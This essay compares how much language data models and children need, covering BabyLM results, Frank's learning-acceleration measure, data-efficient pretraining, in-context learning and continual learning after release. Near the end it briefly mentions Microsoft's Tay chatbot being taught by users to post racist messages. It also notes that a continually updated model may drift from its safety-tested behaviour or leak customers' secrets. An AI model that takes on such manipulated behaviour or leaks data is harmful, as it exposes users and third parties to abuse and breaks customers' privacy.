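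Marcus could cite Geoffrey Hinton, a deep-learning insider who had written that the image-recognition networks of the day might face "exponential inefficiencies that may lead to their demise", because they needed so many extra examples to recognise objects from new angles. Marcus conceded that with infinite data and computation there might be little need for any technique other than deep learning, but he argued that it would do badly where data were scarce.

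The part of the objection about definitions soon proved wrong. In 2020 Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words, such as "Gigamuru" for a Japanese musical instrument, and it used the words in sensible sentences. But GPT-3 had gained this ability by training on far more text than any person reads, so the need for data had grown.

Pinker pressed that point in his June 2022 letter. He wrote that GPT-3 needed half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language after three years. (OpenAI had collected about half a trillion tokens, but GPT-3 trained on only 300 billion.) He offered these figures as evidence on his scientific question of whether people think and speak as GPT-3 does, and they are still good evidence.

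Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) answered Steven Piantadosi in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*. Piantadosi had argued that language models refute Chomsky's approach and that methods for training them on small datasets would inevitably improve. They replied that young adults pass the American law-school admission test without first reading trillions of sentences. They also argued from the mathematics of learning that no learner can acquire every possible pattern from limited data in a reasonable time, so an efficient learner must start with constraints on which patterns it considers. They compared hoping for efficient learning without constraints to hoping for a perpetual-motion machine.

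The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't determine what the constraints have to be. A general preference for simple patterns and a network's architecture both count as constraints. Kodner and colleagues added that if models ever learned from small data, built-in structure would be the reason, and suggested that this structure would amount to some form of innate grammar. By that reasoning, a model that closed the gap would support their view as much as one that didn't.

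### Words heard and words read

Children hear at most 30 to 40 million words by age three, according to Frank's *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026). *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses a figure of about 100 million words for a 13-year-old, with a plausible range of 50 to 200 million. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives a figure of about 350 million for a college-aged person.

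The table divides three models' training text by these figures, using 40 million for the three-year-old and assuming 1.3 tokens per word.

| Model | Training tokens | Words per word heard by age 3 | By age 13 | By college age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion | 5,800 | 2,300 | 660 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1.4 trillion | 27,000 | 11,000 | 3,100 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | 20 trillion | 385,000 | 154,000 | 44,000 |

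Uncertainty about how much language children hear makes little difference to ratios this large. If a 13-year-old has heard twice or half as much as the table assumes, the ratio for Nemotron 3 Ultra is still between 77,000 and 310,000. The ratios have also increased as models have grown, so by this measure the objection is stronger now than when Pinker made it.

### What the word count leaves out

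A child who hears the word "cup" is often looking at one or reaching for it. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as the training text of the largest language models. His estimate assumes 16,000 waking hours, two million optic nerve fibres and about one byte per fibre per second. By that count, children learn from a lot of data. However, most of what the eye takes in repeats what it saw a moment earlier, and children born blind also learn to talk well. Sight probably explains a lot of what children know about objects such as cups, but much less of how they learn grammar.

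Attempts to give models similar advantages have so far been disappointing. BabyLM, an annual contest to train the best model on a child-sized amount of text, has let teams add pictures or learn from a larger "teacher" model. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that no entry with pictures beat the organisers' own baselines in the previous round, and that no entry with a teacher beat the text-only models. This is weak evidence against the importance of sight and social interaction, because only one team entered the picture track and captioned photographs are a poor substitute for a parent who follows a child's gaze.

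Evolution also complicates the comparison, because a newborn's brain already has a great deal of structure. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has called pre-training "crappy evolution". On this view, it is unfair to compare a model's whole training with one childhood. But the human genome has about three billion letters, which at two bits each would fit in 750 megabytes. That is less than a fiftieth of the text GPT-2 trained on, and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. Children therefore can't inherit anything close to that much information. Evolution may instead have given them a very good way of learning and some useful expectations about the world, and engineers could look for equivalents of both.

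Models also learn much more than children do, including dozens of languages, several programming languages and a good deal of medicine and law. A better comparison would be how much text a model needs to learn what a child knows. Models need surprisingly little text to learn grammar. *Reading Without a Reader* tested two models from Pythia, a family of small open models, on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs in which the model should prefer the grammatical sentence. The larger model scored 80.5% after training on about 300 billion tokens. GPT-BERT, which won BabyLM in 2024, scored 81% after training on 10 million words, about 1/23,000 as much text.

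GPT-BERT has some advantages over the other system, since it learns partly by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides of them and reads its small training collection many times. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that a neural network needs hundreds of billions of words to learn grammar this well.

### Training on a child's ration of words

In the main tracks of the BabyLM contest, teams train language models on at most 100 million or 10 million words. Since 2025 the rules have also limited teams to ten passes over the text. The organisers hope that models which learn from less text will be cheaper to develop and will help explain how people learn. The first contest, in 2023, drew more than 30 entries, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025).

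Trained on 100 million words, GPT-BERT scored 86% on BLiMP. That is close to the score of individual people, who agree with BLiMP's answers a little under 90% of the time, while a majority vote of people agrees 96% of the time. But Kodner and colleagues had found shortcuts in the test. In all of its items on subject–verb agreement, the verb agrees with the first noun in the sentence, and in two-thirds of them the verb comes directly after the subject. A model could get full marks on those items by matching the verb to the first noun, without learning the actual rule.

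The gap between models and children is larger on harder tests. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares nine sets of experiments. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on PoSH-Bench, which focuses on constructions that children rarely hear. It scored barely above chance on forming questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help. Children have heard about 50 million words by the age of five, when they process sentences much as adults do. Models also learned about as much grammar from Wikipedia as from speech to children, which suggests that models and children use their input differently. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the experiments neither refute nor establish innate grammar.

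Progress by the contest's own measures has slowed. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no 2025 entry in the 100-million-word track beat GPT-BERT. Some entries matched a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, but all fell short of people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that led the public leaderboard for the 10-million-word track on 8 September 2026. Qiushi Engine, an automated research system at Zhejiang University, designed and trained the model. It averaged 42.25 over nine measures, against 41.80 for the best entry from anyone else. The average combines grammar with measures such as how well a model predicts reading times, so it is not a percentage of language learned, and the individual scores are more informative.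 On questions about everyday physical actions, the leading entries scored between 36% and 41%, where guessing would give 37.5%. In the larger track, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a leading score of 59.5% on a test of basic world knowledge, where guessing would give 50%.

Small amounts of text therefore seem to teach models a fair amount of grammar and very little about the world. *Baby Scale* (2026) found the same pattern in models trained on what individual children heard. Children presumably learn what happens to a dropped cup by dropping one, so the models' poor knowledge of the world reflects the limits of text more than those of neural networks. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) found that models trained on one child's surroundings became specialised to them. However, a program that only tracks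 sequences of five words reproduced much of the same pattern, so some of what these small models learn is evidently just local phrasing.

### How children speed up

Frank has proposed that part of the gap exists because children get better at learning. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, whereas a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

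His model measures this with an exponent, κ. The odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to t^κ, where t is the child's age. Every hour of listening counts the same if κ is 1, and later hours count for more if it is higher. Frank fitted the model to parents' reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, and found average values between 10.6 and 13.3. At 10.6, the odds of saying a given word rise about 2.7-fold between the ages of 20 and 22 months, while at 1 they would rise by a tenth. For GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of children's conversations, κ was about 1.

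The difference is striking, but Frank's figures for children reflect not only cleverer use of language but also growing memory, faster recognition of spoken words and better control of the mouth, and a GPT-2 model does not mature in those ways. The study also covers only small models, which lack the ability to learn a new word from the prompt. That ability is the most likely source of acceleration, and Frank notes that it typically emerges only with vastly more text than children get. The BabyLM organisers met the same limit in 2025 when they tried to replace some extra training with examples in the prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the necessary circuits formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Large models may therefore speed up too, but much later than children.

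### More from the same text

Developers have their own reason to care about data. Each year, web text grows by about 3% while pre-training computation grows fourfold, according to Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They therefore asked how well a developer could train a model on a fixed 200 million tokens with unlimited computation.

The usual approach of using a bigger network and training it repeatedly on the same text eventually made the model worse because it memorised its examples. Kim and colleagues penalised large parameters up to thirty times as heavily as usual, which discourages memorising, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained networks. They estimate that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result. The finished product need not run all the networks, because they could train a single small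 model to imitate eight of them and keep 83% of the benefit. When they gave an existing model further training in mathematics, using 4 billion tokens this way produced better results than using 73 billion normally.

A fivefold saving in data is very useful to a developer, since the web, growing at 3% a year, would take about 55 years to become five times larger. But models use three to five orders of magnitude more data than children, and a fivefold saving is less than one order of magnitude. The main estimate also extrapolates to unlimited computation, so a real project would save less. Still, the work shows that models used so much data partly because developers had plenty of text and little reason to use less.

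### Learning from a few examples in the prompt

In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a dictionary and about 400 translated sentences in Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. Gemini translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Both this result and GPT-6 Astra's performance on the unfamiliar ARC games look like efficient learning by any ordinary standard.

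Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that when models learn from a grammar book, nearly all the benefit comes from its example sentences and very little from its explanations of grammar. That result partly revives Marcus's complaint about learning from explicit statements, at least for 2024 models learning whole systems of rules. Models can easily learn a single definition, such as that of a schmister.

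Critics can object that prompts only work because of trillions of tokens of earlier training. The adult who studied Kalamang also had decades of experience with another language, and nobody counts those years as time spent learning Kalamang. A comparison that includes a model's pre-training should also include a person's whole education, and by that measure models are very inefficient. If the question is how fast each learns something new, the comparison should leave out both, and models are then sometimes as good as people.

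Sutskever thinks the second comparison still favours people. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. He imagined one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and another who practises for 100 and also does well. Most people would expect the student who practised less to have the better career, and he thought models resembled the other one. The two chess masters that Chen and colleagues compared may play equally well, but how quickly each learned is a clue to how well they would do at a new task.

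### Learning after release

What a model learns from a prompt normally disappears when the conversation ends. Its developer fixes the parameters before release and serves the same model to everyone, so it keeps making the same mistakes unless other software supplies a correction. This complaint is also old. Lecture slides from Arizona State University (2022) list "assumes a stable world" among Marcus's 2018 concerns about deep learning.

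Sutton makes the most radical version of the complaint. He told Patel in September 2025 that language models imitate what people have written, whereas animals learn throughout their lives from what happens when they act. He thinks a mind should have no separate training phase. Reinforcement learning now lets language models learn from the results of their actions, which meets part of the objection, but most of that learning still happens before release. Sutskever wants something similar for a more practical reason. He compared a very capable system to an eager 15-year-old who knows little and learns each job by doing it.

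Developers have tried two remedies. The first is memory outside the network. The model writes notes, and software puts the useful ones back into later prompts. Software that carried GPT-6 Astra's reasoning from one step to the next helped it on the ARC games. Qiushi Engine used records over a longer period. Yang and colleagues describe three stages of research in which the system built a model, investigated why some training methods worked, and used the findings to design a better model. The score rose only from 42.02 to 42.25, but the second model did benefit from the earlier findings.

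Notes work well for facts, plans and lessons that a model can put into words. Patel has compared relying on notes to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions. Nobody would learn to play well that way, however good the instructions.

The second remedy is to keep changing the parameters. New training can damage old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Qiushi Engine dealt with this by training its second model on selected targets while also rewarding it for keeping its earlier predictions on ordinary text. Two runs of this method both did better overall than ordinary further training. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write its own study material about a passage and then train on that material. Without seeing the passage again, the model answered 47% of questions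 about it correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it studied more passages, it got worse on the earlier ones.

Some products already learn from use. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, said in September 2025 that it updated its code-completion model several times a day based on which suggestions programmers accepted. One model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. However, it learned what programmers in general like, not how one company's software works.

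None of these examples is a general model that spends months in one workplace, learns what nobody there has written down, and keeps its other abilities. The obstacles include safety and privacy as well as technical difficulty. A model that changes every day may no longer behave as it did in its safety tests, and one that learns from many customers could reveal one customer's secrets to another. Microsoft had a simpler problem in 2016 with Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users. Users taught it to post racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Developers therefore have good reasons to keep parameters fixed even when they know how to update them.

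### Ability, cost and resemblance to people

The data gap is strongest as an argument that language models learn differently from people. Higher test scores cannot refute it, because it is about how a learner reached the score. Models that matched children on BLiMP after 100 million words would weaken the argument, but to refute it, they would also have to learn to form questions as children do, and their learning would have to speed up as children's does.

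As an argument about cost, the data-efficiency objection is stronger in some cases than in others. Nemotron 3 Ultra was trained on about as many words as 150,000 thirteen-year-olds have heard between them, but a developer can copy the trained model at almost no cost, while every child has to learn English separately. Needing so much data therefore matters little for a widely used model in a language with plenty of text. It matters much more for a language with little text, such as Kalamang, for which no developer could buy a trillion words at any price. Bazin and colleagues report that BabyBabelLM, a collection for training small models in 45 languages, has 100 million words for some languages and only a million for others.

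Critics' weakest argument is that models cannot become highly capable because they need far more data than people do. Models trained on enormous amounts of data have proved theorems that people, who learn from much less, could not. In mathematics and programming, models can also generate their own practice material, because a computer can check the answers. Marcus allowed for this in 2018 by limiting his objection to problems where data is scarce, though he and others later drew broader conclusions.

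Learning after release affects ability more directly. METR's time horizons measure the kind of work a newcomer does, but in many jobs most of an employee's value comes later, from knowing which customer always pays late and which part of the software breaks. A model can use such knowledge if somebody writes it down. If nobody does, a model with fixed parameters and poor notes will still work like a newcomer after six months, however much data it was trained on.
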